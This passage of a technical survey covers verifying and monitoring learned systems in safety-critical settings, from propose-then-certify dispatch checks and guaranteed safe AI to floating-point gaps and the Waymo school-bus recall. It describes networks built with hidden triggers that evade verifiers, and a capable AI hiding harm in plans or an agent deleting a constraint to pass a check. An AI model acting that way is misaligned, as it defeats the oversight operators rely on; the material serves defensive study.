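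If a program can check the network's output, such as a schedule or a piece of code, engineers can verify each output instead of the network itself. This requires enough time to run the check before the system acts on the output, and a list of rules that covers the harms that matter.

Restricting the available actions is simpler where it works. A language model that can only choose among ten verified picking routines can't run a dangerous one, though it may choose a slow one. The routines must also be safe in every order. For example, opening a valve and starting a pump may each be harmless alone but flood a building when combined.

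Finally, the operator can withhold authority from the model, so that it advises and a person or a validated program decides. This suits irreversible actions and harms that nobody can specify precisely. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, although they can help people state what they want and review evidence. They point to the airspace management system that the US Federal Aviation Administration fielded in September 2026, which leaves air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. When a person decides, the protection depends on how well they check the advice, and people tend to check less well as the advice improves.

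### Propose, then certify

Dai and colleagues use "propose-then-certify" to mean checking each output of a learned component with conventional optimisation software. The software tests a proposed plan against every hard constraint. If the plan fails, the software repairs it or, if it can't, triggers an override or a conservative policy.

Suppose a grid operator needs 300 megawatts for the next hour from three generators, A, B and C. A can supply up to 160 MW at £20 per megawatt-hour. B costs £30 and can supply between 40 and 80 MW, because it can't change its output quickly. C costs £50 and can supply up to 100 MW. A and B share a line that carries at most 220 MW. A language model reads the forecasts and outage notices and proposes 160, 80 and 50 MW.

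| Constraint | Proposed plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total is 300 MW | 290 (fails) | 300 |
| A supplies at most 160 MW | 160 | 150 |
| B supplies 40 to 80 MW | 80 | 70 |
| C supplies at most 100 MW | 50 | 80 |
| A and B together supply at most 220 MW | 240 (fails) | 220 |

To repair the plan, the optimiser looks for the closest one that satisfies every constraint:

minimise (*a* − 160)² + (*b* − 80)² + (*c* − 50)², subject to all five constraints.

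The line limit forces C up to at least 80 MW, and the smallest change to the other two is to cut each by 10.

If C could supply only 70 MW, no plan would work, because 220 + 70 is only 290. The optimiser can then identify a smallest set of conflicting constraints, here the total, the line limit and C's maximum. Removing any one of them would make a plan possible. Dai and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which AI agents use such reports to correct faulty optimisation models. This helps engineers debug a model, but an agent with the same freedom in operation could delete the line limit and produce a plan that overloads the line. In operation, the system should instead use a fallback that people have agreed in advance, such as calling on reserves or disconnecting 10 MW of demand.

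Repairs are harder when decisions are discrete, such as which lorry carries which load, because the optimiser can't make fractional changes. Dai and colleagues would use an integer optimiser for these decisions, log every repair, and treat repeated repairs as a warning that may lead to tighter limits or human review.

The repaired plan costs £9,100, while the cheapest valid plan (160, 60 and 80 MW) costs £9,000. The optimiser could have found the cheapest plan without the language model. The model's proposal is more useful when the problem is too large to solve from scratch in time, or when some of the information arrives as text. But the limits must come from a trusted source. If the language model also reads the outage notice and enters the line's limit as 240 MW, the optimiser will accept a plan that overloads the line.

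All the checks in this example are exact arithmetic, so the model can safely try again after a rejection. A statistical check, such as one on the probability of a shortage, would bring back the problem of repeated proposals.

### Harms outside the constraints

The repaired plan could still cause harm. If generator A fails, the grid loses 150 MW, and the listed constraints don't require a reserve to cover the loss. Engineers know how to write that constraint, so leaving it out is an ordinary mistake. If the demand forecast is wrong, the plan's supply will match the forecast but not the actual demand.

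Other harms appear only over many plans. C might be an old diesel plant beside a housing estate, running every evening because the line is full. If a rule disconnects whichever district costs least to cut off, the same district will keep losing power. Each hour's plan passes, and checking plans one at a time can't detect the pattern.

Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints, such as capacity and the conservation of stock, from semantic ones, which concern attributes and preferences such as fairness. Engineers can turn some semantic constraints into numbers, for example by capping the hours per year that any district may lose power, but someone still has to anticipate the harm and choose the cap. The check also doesn't cover the model's words, so no constraint on megawatts would prevent a false but persuasive explanation from convincing an operator to override a correct rejection.

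### What recent systems have achieved

GURU, a commercial system described by Grosvenor and colleagues, applies this division of labour to engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them, and validated physics software makes the final decision. In one application, GURU sets up airflow simulations for unfamiliar aircraft shapes. The share of simulations that ran to a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 single attempts (95% confidence interval about 65% to 82%). Without the rules engine, the system's success rate at capturing the thin layer of slowed air along the aircraft's surface fell by 13 percentage points. In assessing collision risk between orbiting objects, a specialised model combined with validated orbital calculations scored highest of five methods, ahead of fully fine-tuned language models.

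These are the company's own results, and they measure usefulness more than safety. A failed airflow simulation only wastes computer time, so the 74% doesn't indicate how many dangerous actions the rules would let through. GURU's control of teams of 200 aircraft is simulated, and Grosvenor and colleagues describe several of its mechanisms for reactor control as research targets.

For logistics, Dai and colleagues cite a late-2025 laboratory study of the Beer Game, a classroom supply-chain simulation known for producing the bullwhip effect. Teams of language-model agents achieved lower total costs than human teams. Their performance and stability depended heavily on the rules around the agents, including what information they shared and what limits applied to extreme orders. The lower total cost is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a rare extreme order.

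### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to place very capable AI systems behind the same kind of check. Their verifier uses a world model to predict the consequences of a system's behaviour or outputs and checks them against a safety specification, so it doesn't matter how the system was built or whether anyone understands its internal workings. They compare today's AI testing to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

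They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A formally verified simplification of physical law |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people want, in every context |
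| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated search for failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure |

In their view, strong guarantees require a verifier at one of the top three of eleven levels. The lowest of those three requires the verifier to establish how much of the state space it has not yet covered.

A world model can describe some parts of a system more precisely than others. For a power grid, it could use strict physics for the lines and a much looser description of the customers, such as allowing demand to be anywhere from 280 to 320 MW. The plan would then have to be safe throughout that range.

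The guarantee should also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but only 49% for a month. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

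A value for ε needs evidence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn world models that have measurable error and are open to formal analysis. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning and execution.

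### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a mathematical "gatekeeper". Its founders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a gatekeeper. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

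The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it cancelled the part that would have developed specialised machine-learning systems because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

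According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects can finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. One of the earlier teams, which is working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with industrial partners on tests.

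The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its largest demonstrations will now be in software, where a world model is easiest to build, though grids and supply chains remain possible later applications. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure in modelling physical systems. The original claim about physical systems may therefore still be right, but the programme will test it less than its founders planned.

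### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified properties of its onboard software but not the physical landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers the biological proposals far beyond the state of the art.

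Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For instance, one might prove that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the whole body. Requiring this proof would also block some useful gene therapies. The reply is convincing for a power grid or a braking car, because engineers know the relevant physics and can bound what they don't know. But checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells is well beyond current practice.

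People are harder to model because, although it is safe to assume that a pedestrian moves no faster than a sprinter, there is no comparable bound on what a persuasive message might lead someone to do. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how to build a sound model of human psychology. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on the actions of particular individuals, and recommends it for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. This concession removes much of the disagreement about operations. It also means that a guarantee for a dispatch plan provides little assurance about the same model's conversation with the operator.

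A second objection is that specifications omit harms. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm can stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it. In reply, Ammann proposes specifying the states the system must avoid rather than everything people value, and sometimes requiring only that a backup controller can still recover. AI tools can also search for cases the rules miss. These measures make the list of constraints easier to review, but they don't show that it is complete.

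A capable system might also hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only acceptable answer, so that the system can only give it or decline. In the dispatch example, the operator could require the cheapest valid plan. Since *c* = 300 − *a* − *b*, the cost is

20*a* + 30*b* + 50*c* = 15,000 − 20(*a* + *b*) − 10*a*.

The line limits *a* + *b* to 220 and the generator limits *a* to 160, so the cost is at least 15,000 − 4,400 − 1,600 = £9,000. Only the plan of 160, 60 and 80 MW costs that little, so the model has no choice between plans to exploit.

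The calculation also bears on the objection that proofs take too much work, because someone who couldn't have found it can still check it in a minute. Much larger proofs are also easier to check than to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. Finding proofs has historically taken experts a lot of work, but AI tools are reducing this, as the drone proofs in *ScenicProver* illustrate. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs and considered modelling and specification more difficult. Ammann partly agrees in a 2026 thesis, which identifies the specifications and assumptions as the parts people must audit most carefully. The effort of finding proofs therefore looks like the weakest of these objections, though deciding what to prove still takes work.

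### The incompleteness argument

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), a preprint from April 2026, claims that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The argument uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a string *x*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will print them.

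Hasan encodes a single decision as a string *x* that contains the input, the system's output and the policy. P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem concerns any fixed proof system that is sound and whose proofs a program can list. For all sufficiently large *n*, such a system can't prove any statement of the form "P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. A program could then list all proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes "P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*" for some *x*, and print that *x*. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the search, plus roughly log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million.

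The theorem is correct, but the difficulty comes entirely from "K(*x*) > *n*". Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a fixed proof system can't prove that a string's complexity exceeds some threshold, and the argument works without P(*x*). Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that a decision complies without proving anything about its complexity.

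The dispatch problem is a counterexample. A plan for a million generators, with outputs chosen at random within their limits, is extremely complex, but a program can still compare each output with its limit and add up the total. It will certify every compliant plan, however complex. The same is true of any policy for which a program can always determine compliance.

Other policies are undecidable. For example, no program can determine, for arbitrary software, whether it will ever issue a forbidden command. For such policies, every sound proof system misses some true cases. This limit follows from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s and doesn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

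Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision instead of relying on one universal verifier. This is good engineering, but it wouldn't avoid the claimed limit. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof that a fixed checker accepts, so a decision the system couldn't certify would have no such proof to attach.

Even if no checker could certify every safe decision, one could still certify many of them. The grid operator needs only one acceptable plan each hour. A checker that accepted only plans with a 10% margin on the line would reject many safe plans, but every plan it accepted would respect the line limit. An incomplete checker like this causes extra rejections and more frequent use of the fallback, both of which an operator can measure.

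## Checking that the deployed network is the one that was verified

Verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the device runs a program that rounds almost every result. Researchers call this difference the implementation gap.

A short sum is enough to show it. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and

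2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

Double precision (64 bits) keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts before it adds. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On a GPU, the order can vary from run to run.

### Two kinds of soundness

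In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if it never certifies a false property of the exact function. They call it practically sound if it never certifies a property that the deployed program can violate under some order of operations its environment allows. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the exact value lies between them. If a verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, every step is exact, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A device that adds 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 from left to right rounds away each 1 and gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

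Interval arithmetic covers the device's result if it uses the same order, precision and rounding as the device. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, and simple rules for finding it can fail. For example, adding the largest number first does not always give the lowest total, even though small numbers can be lost to rounding when added to a large one. With 2²⁴ and three terms of 1.25, that order gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the small terms first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method stays fast as the number of terms grows.

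### Networks built to change their behaviour

An attacker can exploit this gap. Szász and colleagues added a small component to a classifier of handwritten digits that responds to the precision or the order of the additions rather than to the image. The classifier is 98.11% accurate in most environments, where the component has no effect, but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in environments that trigger the component. For one of these networks, running ten images at a time instead of one, on the same GPU with the same library, was enough to switch between the two behaviors.

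They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks:

| What triggers the wrong answers | Tested environments that triggered them | Verifier configurations that missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

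The four configurations that detected the "harder" network may have done so only because their intervals happened to be wide enough or their order of additions happened to differ. β-CROWN, one of the verifiers that missed it, is a core part of the tool that came first in the 2025 verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it maintains floating-point soundness. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

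The attacker must control the weights and know the environment, so the attack is a bigger concern for an operator who buys a network with a certificate than for one who trains the network in-house.

### How often ordinary rounding changes a decision

Without an attacker, 32-bit rounding rarely seems to matter. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined local-robustness certificates for three image classifiers. Rounding produced false certificates only for distances of about two millionths or less, far below the 0.14 to 0.3 normally used. At the normal distances, a search found no image that refuted a certificate.

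Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks, up to 7.9% of those issued. The certifier had computed everything exactly, so more precise verification would not have helped.

Tests on text classifiers found similar effects. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) changed only how many texts the program handled at once. In 32-bit arithmetic, no label changed in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, a 16-bit format, one predicted probability moved by 56.7 percentage points, and some labels changed, mostly where the top two classes were nearly tied. But *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found no changed decisions in its random trials with two 16-bit formats, so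 the effect depends on the network and the inputs. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that changing only the order of additions can cause unaltered inputs near a decision boundary to be misclassified, and that standard tests may overstate robustness by up to 4.6%.

A worst-case proof has to cover near-ties between output scores, even though they usually have little effect on average accuracy. A control loop can bring the system to a near-tie. For example, if a collision-avoidance network's scores change smoothly as its preferred advisory switches from left to right, the two scores are equal at some point. Near that point, rounding can decide which advisory the pilot receives, so a closed-loop proof should allow for both.

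### Other changes between the proof and the product

| Change | How it can void the proof | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Storing values as small integers shifts the outputs | Verifying the integer version, or bounding its difference from the original |
| Compression | Deleting weights or training a smaller copy creates a different function | The same; a retrained copy usually needs its own proof |
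| Format conversion | The converter mistranslates an operation or changes a setting | Comparing outputs before and after, especially near decision boundaries |
| Preprocessing | Different scaling, cropping or padding changes what the network receives | Comparing the arrays that reach the network, or verifying the preprocessing with it |
| Timing | Commands arrive later than the closed-loop model assumes | Measuring response times on the fully loaded device, with a fallback for missed deadlines |
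| Weight update | The proof concerned the old weights | Comparing the weights' digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate |

Quantisation usually causes much larger errors than 32-bit rounding. Suppose a neural network for a power grid outputs a generator's power, from 0 to 100 megawatts, as an 8-bit integer. The 256 possible values are about 0.39 megawatts apart, so rounding can shift the output by almost 0.2 megawatts. That is nearly twice the tightest limit on power imbalance at a bus in the ml4acopf example.

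Conversion can change a network's decisions with little effect on its accuracy. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four standard tools and compared every decision with the original's. In one 8-bit version of an image classifier, accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, but 4.07% of decisions changed. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and about 100 other images went from one wrong label to another. Two versions made with different calibration images, which the tool uses to set the integer scales, disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images.

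Rane's remedy is to test the converted model on 200 inputs, chosen before conversion, for which the original model's top two class scores are closest. The converted model fails the check if any of these decisions changes. The check caught all 46 versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test, and raised no false alarms on 35 exact conversions. It is a good test, but passing it does not prove that every decision is unchanged. For a verified network, engineers could add the inputs on which the proof had the smallest margin.

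The same 8-bit file can behave differently on two devices. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) found that devices agreed on all 1,000 test inputs when they used the same integer routines, but on only 958 to 965 when they did not. Agreement between devices also doesn't mean that either one is running the verified function. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), two processor cores gave identical 8-bit results on 500 images for each of two networks, but the 8-bit networks disagreed with their 32-bit originals on 40 and 34 of those images.

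**Format conversion** can be exact. All 34 of Rane's strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision, but one tool's default setting allowed a less precise number format and changed 9 of 7,854 decisions on one network. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 reported problems with converters to ONNX, a common exchange format, and found that a third involved models that computed wrong results. That is a share of reported failures, not of all conversions. The verification competition takes its networks in ONNX, so a network trained in another framework may go through one conversion before the proof and another after it.

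Preprocessing had the largest effect in the study by Kasa and colleagues. Programs often pad short texts with filler to make all texts in a batch the same length. Changing the padded length altered about 10% of labels, because some models number words by their position in the padded text. Higher numerical precision would not fix this, because the network receives a different input.

Timing matters even if every output is correct. The robot in the earlier example is safe when it updates its speed every second but hits the wall when it updates every 1.5 seconds. A slower chip could cause that delay without any change to the network's weights.

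### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to prove a stronger property than the system needs. If the limit on an imbalance is 0.001 and the deployed program can differ from the exact function by at most 0.0002, engineers can prove a limit of 0.0008 for the exact function. This requires a bound on the difference that holds for every input, which is difficult to find.

Murray derives such a bound for classifiers. Let *m* be the gap between the top score and another class's score, *L* the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input, and ε the distance to cover. The usual certificate requires *m* > *L*ε for every other class. Murray requires

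*m* > *L*ε + *E*,

where *E* bounds the rounding errors in the network's outputs at the test image and at every input within ε of it. The bound grows with the size of the numbers involved. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, the textbook bound on the error is about 4, which covers the actual error of 1. The bound on a sum of this kind also holds for any order of additions.

The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the normal distances. On a normally trained digit classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, the certified share of test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. The check doesn't reduce the number of certified images in 64-bit arithmetic, but it can't certify any in 16-bit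 arithmetic. Murray leaves hardware-specific routines to future work, and the certifier's own code is unverified.

Fixed-point arithmetic makes rounding errors easier to bound, as in the closed-loop proofs with Daisy, but engineers have to establish the range of every variable in advance. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate a verifier's claims, and they also suggested quantised networks as a solution. If the network is quantised, the proof has to cover the integer network itself, including how the device's routines round.

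Verifying the program directly would cover both its arithmetic and its code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts in 11% of cases and incorrect ones in 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

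The same study shows why such checks are useful. The function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as *x* rises in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003. A proof that an estimate of remaining life never falls when a given reading rises may therefore not hold on the device.

Reproducible builds are a more practical step. Engineers fix the compiler, libraries and settings so that the same source always produces the same program, then record the program's digital fingerprint and check it on each device. This catches a wrong or altered file, but not a difference in how two processors run the same file. Also fixing the order of additions can make results identical whatever the batch size. Kasa and colleagues found that this added almost no time for single inputs and made large batches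 1.3 to 1.5 times slower.

After a weight update, the old proof may still be useful. Suppose it showed that an imbalance never exceeds 0.0006, and the limit is 0.001. If engineers can prove that the update changes the imbalance by at most 0.0003 for every permitted demand, the new network stays within 0.0009 and needs no further proof. Tools exist for comparing two networks this way, but Murray notes that they assume exact arithmetic for both.

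A larger update needs a new proof, but the verifier doesn't always have to start from scratch. Many verifiers split a hard problem into a tree of cases, such as whether a certain neuron is active. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the old tree for an updated network of the same design and drops splits that helped little. The verifier still proves every case with the new weights, so a poor choice of splits can slow the proof but can't make it unsound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that how much computation incremental methods save depends heavily on the problem, and that some updates may require substantial recomputation. An operator who retrains every week should therefore plan for a full proof each time, or rely on a safety filter whose proof doesn't depend on the weights. The filter's code, arithmetic and timing still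 need checking on the device.

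## Keeping the guarantee's assumptions true in operation

A device can run exactly the program that engineers verified and still cause an accident, because the proof also depends on assumptions about the road, the sensors and the people involved. These conditions can change after deployment, so the operator has to keep checking that the assumptions hold.

### Giving each assumption a signal

The car in the perception-contract example travels at 20 metres per second, needs 50 metres to stop, and brakes whenever its camera network puts a pedestrian 53 metres away or less. An operator could monitor its main assumptions as follows, with illustrative thresholds:

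| Assumption | Signal | Alarm threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error: the camera never overstates distance by more than 3 m | Camera distance minus radar distance | 2.5 m | Use the shorter distance |
| Dynamics: the brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Measured braking in hard stops | 4.5 m/s² | Lower the speed limit |
| Other agents: nobody steps out from a hidden spot within 50 m | Parked vehicles that could hide a person | Any within 50 m | Slow until the car could stop short of them |
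| Operating domain: dry roads in daylight | Rain and light sensors, forecasts | Any rain, or dusk | End the trip |
| Human response: remote assistants answer correctly | Test questions with known answers | Any error in the last 300 | Require a second assistant to agree |

The thresholds follow from the proof. If the radar is accurate to within half a metre, the camera's error is at most 3 metres as long as the two sensors differ by no more than 2.5 metres. If the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the car can still stop within 50 metres from a speed of 18 metres per second, so lowering the speed limit to 18 restores the guarantee. For an assistant, 300 correct answers in a row give 95% confidence that its error rate on such questions is below 1%.

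Dai and colleagues would also assign an owner to each alarm and strengthen the response as the problem persists. A single breach of a hard threshold restricts the permitted actions, repeated breaches switch the system to a conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person to authorise each commitment. Each time, the system logs its state, the trigger, the action and the reason.

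### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how far each input lies from the training data. It might measure the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal features, or how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) warns that simple methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often give them scores that overlap substantially with those of familiar inputs. Suppose familiar images score 0 on average and unfamiliar ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 flags 2.3% of familiar images and misses half of the unfamiliar ones. At ten images a second, that is about 820 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts false alarms to about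 one an hour, but the detector then misses 98% of unfamiliar images. Combining several frames helps, though less than it would if their errors were independent.

Familiar features can also occur in an unfamiliar combination. A network may have trained on rain by day and on dry roads by night, but never on rain by night. Valentin asks whether such an input should count as unfamiliar even if the network handles it well, and suggests investigating this by withholding random combinations from training. A detector that uses only the network's internal features also can't distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one if the network gives both the same features, a problem called feature collapse.

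Newer detectors may separate the scores better, but the system must also respond adequately to what they detect. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. The car correctly detected water that might be impassable, but its response was inadequate because it slowed down and kept driving.

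### Comparing predicted and observed motion

A monitor can test the equations of motion directly by predicting the next state and comparing it with the measured one. If the car brakes at a commanded 5 metres per second squared for half a second, its speed should fall from 20 to 17.5 metres per second. A measured speed of 18 metres per second means the brakes delivered only 4 metres per second squared. If each speed reading is accurate to 0.1 metres per second, measurement error can explain at most 0.4 metres per second squared of the shortfall of 1.

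The check works only when the car uses the capability it tests. On a slippery road that allows braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared, gentle braking at 2 looks normal. The operator then needs an indirect signal, such as road temperature, or an occasional hard braking test where it is safe.

### Detecting a change in the rate of failures

Some assumptions fail gradually, and no single observation proves it. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small pieces of evidence. If *x*ₜ is the number of failures in week *t*, the chart's value is

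*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

and it raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to detect, so *S* tends to fall back to zero in normal weeks and climb after a change.

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, an average of 1.5 times a week, according to the school district. Suppose an operator regards 0.5 a week as the normal rate and wants to detect a rise to 1.5. For independent events, the best allowance is (1.5 − 0.5)/ln(1.5/0.5), or 0.91, which rounds to 1. Weekly counts of 1, 2, 0, 3 and 2 give chart values of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 3, so a threshold of 3 triggers an alarm in the fifth week.

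| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms, at 0.5 a week | Average time to a true alarm, at 1.5 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 2 | 46 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| 3 | 174 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| 4 | 633 weeks | 7.7 weeks |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds less than two weeks of delay, which is worthwhile for minor faults. With a threshold of 3, cars pass eight or nine more school buses, on average, before the alarm. If a failure could kill a child, an operator should investigate it the first time it happens and use the chart only to decide whether the rate has changed.

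The operator should also chart violations per bus encounter rather than the raw count, because doubling the fleet doubles the violations even if the cars drive no worse. Running many charts multiplies the false alarms. With one chart for each of 20 cities and a threshold of 3, a false alarm would occur about every nine weeks.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

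Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It judged that similar incidents had very likely happened earlier, given the miles the fleet was covering.

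The Atlanta incident led Austin's school district to review video from its bus cameras. An assistant police chief for the district told Fox 7 Austin that bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*), but the video showed repeated violations.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for its signals. Waymo knew of no collisions and attributed 12 citations to the fault.

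In its 20 November letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

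The five violations didn't show whether the fix worked, since some cars received it as late as 17 November. By 23 January 2026, Waymo had received at least four more in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and late installation is less likely to explain these. That is about 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 before, so the update probably helped, but the law allows no violations.

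The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these cases in detail. On a clear, dry morning on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo car.

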